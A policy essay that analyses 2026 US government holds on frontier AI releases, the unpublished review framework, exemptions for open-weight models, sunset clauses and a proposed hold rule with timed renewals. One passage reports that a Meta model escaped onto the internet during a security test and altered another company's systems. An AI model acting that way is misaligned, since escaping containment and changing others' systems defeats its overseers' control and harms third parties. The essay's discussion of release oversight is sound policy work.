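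The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 no longer needed a license. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) says this ended an 18-day standoff. Fable 5 was available again on July 1.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

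While that hold was still in force, officials asked OpenAI to limit an upcoming release. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that this was the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview.

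On June 26, OpenAI gave a small group of partners, but not the public, access to GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gave no date for general availability beyond "in the coming weeks". The company called the limit a short-term step and objected to making such a process the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users.

Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared the model after technical testing and talks with OpenAI executives, and that the company set the public launch for July 9. The preview had lasted 13 days.

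In the halving example, a hold of 18 days reduces a model's value by about 7% and one of 13 days by about 5%, compared with 11% for a full 30-day wait. Judged by average value alone, the two companies had little to complain about, but on June 12 nobody at Anthropic could know whether the hold would last 18 days or 18 months, and its customers had to decide immediately whether to move their work to another model.

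### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials went through it with selected companies the next day.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the framework based on accounts from people briefed at those meetings. The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During a 30-day review before release, the models stay in high-security storage, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employees' access. Officials from several agencies take part, so no single office is responsible. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly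 ready for release.

The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after their release. Hess describes an exemption for American open-weight models, while Axios mentions no limit to American models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), an industry source treats any restriction on Chinese models as a separate dispute, still under negotiation.

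The administration decided not to publish the text. This left the public and much of the industry without the thresholds or the list of trusted partners, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Officials said the secrecy was justified by national security and because the document was still changing, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). One critic cited there, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, accepted that the tests might need to be secret but saw no good reason to hide how the program works.

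It is sensible to keep cyber tests confidential but publish the deadlines, the definition of a covered model and the way to challenge a decision. If a test were published, developers could train models to pass it without making them safer. Publishing the other information would not help attackers.

In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller companies and open-source developers had generally been left out of the August briefings. The text was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner wrote about it.

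The administration had also just withdrawn its request that American developers not give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, according to a newspaper report summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal gave developers more freedom, but a company that had planned its testing around the request had to change its schedule again.

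| 2026 event | End date known at the start? | What ended the wait, or would end it | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 order | A maximum of 30 days, for the first step only | The developer's planned release to trusted partners | Fixed window, voluntary |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No | A government decision, after new safeguards and commitments (18 days) | Open-ended hold |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | No, only "coming weeks" | White House clearance, after testing and talks (13 days) | Open-ended hold |
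| August framework | A reported 30 days | The end of the review | Fixed window, voluntary |

All four concerned closed models. None of them set a date for publishing anyone's weights.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. OpenAI agreed to its limited preview two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's model, so its consent was hardly free. The argument is persuasive about the pressure on companies, but they could have planned better under an ordinary license, since a licensing law normally includes criteria, a procedure and a right of appeal. The Center wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on AI models, including open ones, but with mandatory disclosure and court review. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also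 calls for a statute, one that defines what each agency does and has CAISI lead the evaluations.

### Whether to exempt open weights

The exemption seems the wrong way round for safety, because Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours and release it again with a better filter, but nobody can recall published weights.

One of the three main arguments for the exemption is that there is little point in reviewing safeguards that any user can remove. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that officials took this view. But the June order calls for a test of what a model can do in a cyberattack, and that ability remains after the safeguards are gone, so the argument would be good only against a review limited to safeguards. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both tested versions of their open models that they had trained to comply with harmful requests, and a government could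 do the same.

The argument from competition is stronger. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wanted the world to prefer American open models, and Chinese developers would not have to wait for an American review. Even a short delay would give them an advantage without keeping comparable weights off the internet.

The export rule that the Biden administration published in January 2025 is also a precedent. It covered the weights of certain closed models but excluded published ones, as *The Open Weight Paradox* describes. The precedent shows that officials of both parties found open weights hard to control, but it does not show that excluding them was right.

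*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) opposes both banning open models and exempting them from the review. Its best example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, which would apparently exempt that version from the review. An exemption for open models lets a company avoid review by publishing the weights, which it cannot undo.

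MacCarthy's answers to the practical objections are less convincing. To the objection that users can remove safeguards from open models, MacCarthy replies that they can also remove them from closed models, for example through fine-tuning. But the provider of a closed model can inspect or refuse a fine-tuning job. On enforcement, MacCarthy argues that American law can reach the sites that host weights and the cloud companies that run them, which would keep most ordinary users from getting a banned model. A determined group abroad could still get a copy, and MacCarthy concedes that preventing that would take international cooperation, especially with China.

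An exemption based on capability would avoid the Meta problem. A representative of Reflection AI, an American open-model startup, reportedly asked for such exemptions when officials and companies discussed the program in June. Most open models would qualify, since they usually trail the best closed ones by several months. Britain may also decide to review the most capable open models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, includes stronger safeguards for irreversible release in its list of ten gaps in AI regulation.

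### What open-weight developers fear

In July, *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) predicted that the government would ban or indefinitely delay open models that were meaningfully more capable than GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2. Lambert feared that officials would raise the threshold more slowly for open models than for closed ones, because closed models are easier to secure and their makers have more effective lobbyists.

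Three weeks later, the framework exempted open models, so this fear had not come true. But developers cannot rely on the exemption. According to Mitchell, officials told companies at the August meeting that they might add open models later. A startup that begins training in January and plans to publish in September cannot know whether the exemption will still exist, and it may not find out immediately if the government changes the unpublished text.

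The two June holds also ended in ways that would not work for open weights. Anthropic got its model back partly by adding a filter on its own servers, but anyone who downloads weights can run them without the filter. The government could approve OpenAI's users one customer at a time because OpenAI controlled access. An open-weight developer under the same kind of hold could let approved partners use the model on its servers, but it would have no equivalent fix to offer before publishing the weights, so its hold might last much longer than 18 days.

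A 30-day window would burden developers far less. The developer in the halving example would lose 11% of the model's value, but it could arrange financing and tell its customers when to expect the weights. Small companies would still have to pay for the secure storage and access logs that the August framework reportedly requires.

### Dates that move

Legislators and officials can change a date set in a statute, though supporters of fixed delays often treat it as certain. For example, the REAL ID Act of 2005 set new standards for the identity cards that Americans need to board domestic flights. The original deadline was May 2008, but after repeated postponements, airports began to enforce the rule 17 years later, in May 2025.

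The law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban set a deadline of January 19, 2025, and allowed one extension of up to 90 days. President Trump signed five orders postponing enforcement, and the sale closed a year after the original deadline. Colorado's legislature also postponed the start of the state's 2024 AI act, from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

Those postponements mostly gave people more time to comply. Extending a hold on model weights would instead make developers wait longer, but the political pressure to do it could be just as strong. If a serious cyberattack happened in the fifth month of a six-month delay, few legislators would want to defend releasing another powerful model a few weeks later.

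Suppose a law sets a six-month delay, and each time the delay is due to end, officials have an even chance of extending it by another six months. The average wait is 12 months, and one model in four waits longer than a year. On average, a model retains 33% of its value at release, compared with 25% under a reliable 12-month delay. But a developer who prepares a launch for month 6 will have to postpone it half the time, and cannot prevent further extensions by meeting a standard.

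A proof-of-safety rule can be more predictable for developers than a statutory delay that officials keep amending. If the regulator published its criteria, a developer could estimate its chance of approval. If the regulator also aimed, like the FDA, to decide 90% of applications within a set period, and met that target, the developer could estimate when it would get an answer.

A legislature could make a fixed delay more reliable by applying any extension only to models whose wait has not yet begun. Developers could then borrow money and sign contracts with more confidence. But the government would have to allow a model's weights to be released on the original date even if tests during the wait had shown that the model was dangerous.

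## Sunset clauses and rules that combine a date with evidence

A law can set an end date for every hold and still let the regulator extend a hold on good evidence. This end date is a kind of sunset clause, a provision that ends something on a set date unless somebody renews it. But many sunset clauses would not give a developer a release date.

### What a sunset clause can end

A sunset clause can end the hold on one model, a rule for a class of models, or the statute behind both.

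| What ends | If nobody renews it | Who must act to renew it |
|---|---|---|
| The hold on one model | The developer may publish that model | The regulator or a court |
| A rule for a class, such as all models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Models in the class no longer need a review | The regulator, usually by making a new rule |
| The statute | The regulator loses its power over every model | The legislature (in the United States, normally both houses of Congress and the president) |

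Suppose a statute creates an evidence gate and expires on December 31, 2029. A developer that finishes a model in January 2027 and never satisfies the regulator waits almost three years for the statute to lapse, while one that finishes in November 2029 and also never satisfies the regulator waits a few weeks. The expiration date doesn't depend on either model, and Congress could renew the statute in the last week of December. A rule for a class of models has the same problem. A 90-day hold on one model, by contrast, ends on a date the developer can plan around, unless the regulator acts against that model again.

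When a statute expires, developers could also publish every held model on the same day, including any dangerous ones, unless the law provides for holds already in force. The first US bankruptcy law, passed in 1800 for five years, let cases already under way continue after it expired, as Gersen (2007) recounts in *Temporary Legislation*. A law on weights could likewise keep existing holds in force until their own end dates. Congress repealed the bankruptcy law after three years, so a sunset date doesn't guarantee that a law will last until then.

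### How often expiring laws are renewed

Gersen, a law professor, argues that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing, but that this matters greatly because passing any law takes effort. A permanent law stays in force until its opponents assemble a majority to repeal it, while a temporary one lapses unless its supporters assemble a majority to keep it. Elbridge Gerry made this point about a tax on imports in the first Congress, warning that without an end date the president or a single house could block repeal.

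Gersen also argues that sunsets improve decisions, because legislators know little about a new risk when they first respond to it, and an end date makes them reconsider once they know more. Gersen therefore expects temporary laws to do far more good than harm as a response to newly recognized risks. Kysar (2011) disagrees, arguing that sunset provisions do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. This objection seems stronger for statutes than for holds on single models, because a regulator can test a model during a hold, while three years can pass without anyone studying how a statute has worked.

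Expiring laws have had mixed fates. All the examples below come from Gersen except the national emergency.

| Measure | Original term | Who could renew it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| English bankruptcy law of 1705 | 3 years | Parliament | Renewed several times, until 1732 |
| Early American riot acts, except Connecticut's | 1 to 3 years | State legislatures | Lapsed |
| Independent counsel law of 1978 | 5 years | Congress | Renewed several times, then lapsed |
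| Assault weapons ban of 1994 | 10 years | Congress | Lapsed |
| USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 | About 4 years for the expiring powers | Congress | Extended for three months, then mostly renewed |
| National emergency over election interference, 2018 | 1 year | The president | Renewed every year |

These examples are too few, and too far from a random sample, to give a renewal rate, but they suggest that renewal depends on how hard it is to renew. A president can continue a national emergency for another year by sending Congress a notice. The Congressional Record lists the notice that renewed the 2018 emergency for the eighth time, continuing it beyond September 12, 2026.

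Congress sometimes struggles to renew a law for reasons unrelated to the law itself. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking competition law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a long-term renewal of the act stalled partly because of political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency. A statute on model weights could lapse for similar reasons, even if most legislators still thought it was needed.

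A single hold could have the opposite problem, because its end date may do very little to limit its length if the regulator can extend it with a one-page notice.

### A temporary control that ended

The closest working example of a hold with an end date comes from American export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of goods, software and technology that companies may need a license to export. Since 2012 the bureau has also had a temporary category, 0Y521, for items that warrant control but aren't yet on the main list. Commerce can add an item to this category if the Defense and State Departments agree that it may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies the control.

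The control lasts one year unless officials extend it or move the item to a permanent entry. After that, the item normally drops into EAR99, a residual category of items that companies can usually export without a license. Officials can extend the control twice, for a year each time, but only if the government has proposed an international control on the item. Any extension beyond three years requires a senior official to find that it serves national security or foreign policy.

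On January 6, 2020, the bureau applied the category to software that trains a neural network to recognize objects, such as houses and vehicles, in satellite images and similar data. Exporters needed a license to send it to any country except Canada, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021).

The bureau extended the control in January 2021 and again in January 2022. Its second notice, *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), explains both decisions. The government had proposed an international control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export rules. Because of the pandemic, the group did not formally meet in 2020 and had too little time for the proposal in 2021.

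The second extension ran until January 6, 2023. The bureau's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the official table of these temporary controls, lists no later extension, and neither does CustomsMobile's copy of the table, checked in June 2026. The control therefore seems to have lapsed after exactly three years because nobody renewed it.

So an American agency can run a control that ends by default, even for AI software with military uses. But the extensions are a poor precedent for controls on weights. Officials justified them by the slow pace of diplomacy, without offering new evidence that the software was dangerous. They also issued each extension on the day the control was due to end, so exporters could not plan on it either ending or continuing. One-year terms would also be too long for weights, given the current lag between closed and open models.

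### What would expire under recent AI proposals

Several recent AI proposals have three-year sunsets, but those sunsets would not end a hold on a model.

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, drafted a statute called the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mandatory disclosures and mental health during a three-year "learning period". States would regain that power when the period ended.

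The transparency duties in Ball's draft would not expire. A developer that spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years would have to publish a safety framework with its criteria for stopping a release and for widening access in stages. The developer would therefore write its own release standard and would not need a regulator to approve its models.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would let more provisions expire. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors twice a year, but both duties would end after three years. A ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models would also last three years, after which states could legislate again unless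 Congress renewed the ban.

IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes that this draft would not let any federal agency veto a release. But the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July, would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to suspend or limit models that pose an imminent risk of catastrophe, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. With a sunset on that power, a developer would know when the Secretary could no longer suspend any model, but not when a suspension of its own model would end.

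### One combined rule

A law could combine a date with evidence by making each hold short and each renewal harder to justify. Under the rule below, the developer gives 30 days' notice before publishing weights. The notice must include the developer's test results, including those for a version of the model it has retrained to comply with harmful requests. The regulator can then start a 90-day hold and renew it.

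| Day | What the regulator can do | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Start a 90-day hold | Written reasons that name a plausible danger and a way to test for it |
| 120 | Renew the hold | Test results showing substantial help to attackers beyond what public models give |
| 210 | Renew it again | Enough evidence to show that the danger is more likely real than not |
| 300 and every 90 days after | Ask a court to renew it | Clear and convincing evidence of danger |

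If the regulator misses one of these dates, or the court refuses, the developer may publish. "Clear and convincing" is a demanding American standard of proof that courts apply, for example, before committing someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will. The evidence must concern the danger at the time of renewal, so the regulator can't rely on tests that patches or rival models have made obsolete.

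The rule has a minimum wait of 30 days and no backstop date. Only models that give the regulator a specific reason for concern wait an extra 90 days. The 30 days match the limit in the June 2026 executive order, and the 90 days match the limit in its May draft.

The rule works differently for a harmless model, one whose risk falls, one that stays dangerous and one that a foreign developer matches.

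If a model is harmless and the regulator finds nothing to worry about, the developer publishes on day 30. In the earlier example of a model whose value halves every six months, 89% of the value remains on that day. If the regulator starts a hold by mistake, its tests should show that the model gives attackers no substantial help, and the hold ends on day 120 with 63% of the value left. If the regulator wrongly held one harmless model in five, the average wait for a harmless model would be 48 days. Even if it held all of them, they would wait about two months less than under a six-month fixed delay.

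**A model whose risk falls as systems are patched.** Suppose a model is very good at finding software flaws, and defenders get hosted access on day 0. At Landolt and colleagues' rates, the patches are in place around day 133. The first hold ends on day 120, about 13 days too early, and a full renewal runs to day 210, about 77 days too long. Letting the regulator renew for any period up to 90 days would fix this.

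Some patches take longer than others, however. If defenders finish at a constant rate and need six months on average, their chance of being ready is 15% by day 30, 48% by day 120, 68% by day 210 and 81% by day 300. Each renewal therefore adds less protection than the last, which is a good reason to require more evidence for each one. The regulator has to show that the danger remains, so the developer doesn't have to prove that thousands of hospitals have installed a patch. But the tests must cover new flaws as well as patched ones, because attackers could use the weights to look for both.

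Suppose tests keep showing that a model gives real help with making a pathogen for which no vaccine exists. The regulator can probably justify the hold and the two renewals it can grant itself. After that, if "stronger evidence each time" is read literally, the regulator would eventually have to allow the model's release, because at some point the evidence cannot get stronger. The standard therefore has to stop rising once it reaches clear and convincing evidence.

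Frequent renewals also add risk, because a court may misjudge the evidence or an official may miss a date. Suppose each renewal has a 95% chance of success. Keeping the model private for three years takes 11 renewals, and the chance that all of them succeed is 0.95^11, or 57%. If the court could approve a year at a time, the same three years would take five renewals, and the chance would rise to 77%. That still leaves a 23% chance of releasing a model that everyone had good reason to fear. A court should be able to grant longer holds when a danger is unlikely to change, and an existing hold should continue while the court considers a request filed on time.

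Suppose the regulator is holding an American model when a Chinese company publishes the weights of an equally capable one on day 150. The regulator could not justify renewing the hold again on day 210, since a substitute would be available, but the hold would already have lasted 60 days after the match. The developer should be able to request an earlier release and get an answer within, say, 14 days, which would allow release on about day 164.

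This situation could be common, since most capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). If a developer gave notice as soon as its model reached the closed frontier, an open model would match its cyber capabilities between about day 120 and day 210, based on AISI's estimate of the lag. At that pace, the regulator could seldom justify a second renewal for a cyber risk.

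To decide whether a foreign model matches the model under review, the regulator would have to retrain it in the same way and run the same dangerous-capability tests on it. A similar score on a general benchmark would not be enough. The regulator should also compare the hardware the two models need, and it would still need an absolute limit on how dangerous a released model can be.

### Compared with an evidence gate

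The main advantage of the combined rule over an evidence gate is that a safe model held back by mistake is not held back for long. Its main disadvantage is that the regulator may fail to prove a real danger.

The earlier worked example can illustrate the difference between the gate and the combined rule. Suppose its benefits and harms change evenly over the first year, and that under both rules the regulator decides on day 30, misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly stops 20% of safe ones. The gate never releases a model it has stopped, while the combined rule releases the wrongly stopped safe models on day 120, along with any stopped models that are dangerous but that the regulator cannot prove dangerous.

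| Chance that a model is dangerous | Value of the gate | Value of the combined rule if it keeps every dangerous model it stops | Share of those models it can lose before the gate is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.5 | 22.6 | 38% |
| 30% | 5.1 | 9.0 | 10% |

If one model in ten is dangerous, the combined rule is better even when the regulator loses more than a third of its justified holds. If three in ten are dangerous, the rule is better only when the regulator loses no more than one in ten of those holds. The case for the rule is therefore much stronger for models that are probably safe than for models that did badly in a first round of tests.

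The gate would lose most of its disadvantage if the regulator corrected mistaken refusals after a few months. But it would do much worse if Krueger is right that current tests cannot show a model to be safe.

### Ways the rule could fail

A developer that wants to publish on day 120 has a reason to send test records late or in an unusable form, so that the hold expires before the regulator can assess them. The law could pause the countdown until the developer supplies usable records, but only for items that the regulator listed when it started the hold, so that new requests could not postpone the release indefinitely. An independent official could have a week or two to settle any dispute about whether the developer's response is complete.

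A developer could also submit ten slightly different versions of a model at once to overwhelm the reviewers. The regulator should be able to treat them as one model and test the most capable version. A developer that makes its model substantially more capable during the hold should have to give a new notice.

**Renewals could become routine.** This is a serious worry given the annual renewals of national emergencies, and the satellite software control shows that officials may extend a hold for reasons largely unrelated to danger. The rising standard makes it harder to reuse a justification. The regulator should also have to publish its reasons, with secret details removed, and announce each renewal at least two weeks before the hold would end.

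A court that reviews holds on weights should hear from the developer as well as the government, because court approval is not enough by itself. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on secret US government requests for surveillance, approved more than 99% of the applications it decided between 1979 and 2012. In nearly all of those cases, the judges heard only from the government. If the evidence is classified, a lawyer with a security clearance could challenge it on the developer's behalf.

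**An understaffed regulator could let models be released by default.** This is the rule's most serious weakness. The 1976 chemicals law has the same default, though this regulator would have more information than EPA did, because developers would have to send test results with their notice. But if the office received 20 notices a year and could test only eight models, it might never examine the other 12.

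If 15 of the 20 were clearly behind public models, the office would have enough staff to test the other five. If all 20 were ahead in some dangerous area, comparing them with public models would not reduce the number to test, and holding every model for 90 days would only postpone the shortage. Fees from developers could fund more reviewers, as industry fees do at the FDA. A legislature could also reverse the default for the few models that exceed every public model on a published list of dangerous capabilities, so that they stay private until the regulator has examined them. For those models the rule would become an evidence gate, at least until the examination was complete, and the regulator would need a deadline for finishing it.

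**Tests could take longer than 90 days.** Suppose a study of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory takes eight months and begins on day 30. It would end around day 270, after the regulator had needed evidence for two renewals. The law could reduce this problem by requiring developers to finish the longest standard tests before giving notice. Developers could also give notice when they first offer hosted access, so that they would be earning money from the model during part of the wait.

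The regulator could be allowed one renewal before a test is finished if it named the test in its original reasons and the early results pointed to danger. It should not be able to start a new test each time the old one proves inconclusive. If nobody can show by day 300 that the model is dangerous, the developer may publish it. Some models released this way will turn out to be dangerous, and a legislature that finds this unacceptable for biological weapons should openly choose to require proof of safety for that risk.

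### The Manhattan Institute's safe harbor

The Manhattan Institute's October 2026 proposal also combines dates with evidence, but its main purpose is to get more American weights published. Leading AI companies want an antitrust safe harbor, which would protect them from competition law when they work together on security threats such as Chinese theft of their models. The proposal would give them one if they committed to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after the models passed independent risk evaluations.

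The proposal is meant to make releases more predictable for people who build on open models. American companies release weights voluntarily and one model at a time, so a software company cannot plan around the next release. Chinese models are cheap because many companies can host the same weights and compete on price. Regular releases would also bring this competition to American models.

| | Combined rule | Manhattan Institute proposal |
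|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any developer that wants to publish weights | Companies that want the safe harbor |
| What the date does | Ends a hold unless the regulator renews it | Sets when a company should publish |
| If the evidence is inconclusive | The developer may publish | The weights stay private |
| Must the developer publish? | No | Yes, once the model has passed |

The proposal is in effect an evidence gate with a minimum wait and a duty to publish. A company that wants to publish has every reason to help the evaluators finish. But because of that duty, a company that wants the antitrust protection and would rather keep its weights private benefits if the evaluation is delayed or the model fails. A company could easily have that preference, since the Manhattan Institute itself says leading companies keep even their older models private, partly for fear that competitors will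 train copies on them.

A sunset clause could correct this by ending the antitrust protection after a year unless the company had published a model on schedule or the evaluators had found a specific danger in it. A company that delayed would then risk losing that protection, and the evaluators would have to explain why a model failed.

The two approaches could also work together. The safe harbor's schedule would set when a company gives notice, and the combined rule would set how long the regulator could hold the weights after that. Companies would probably choose models somewhat behind their best, and most of those should be ready for release on day 30. The combined rule would still be needed for developers outside the safe harbor, including any startup that wanted to publish a model more dangerous than those already available.
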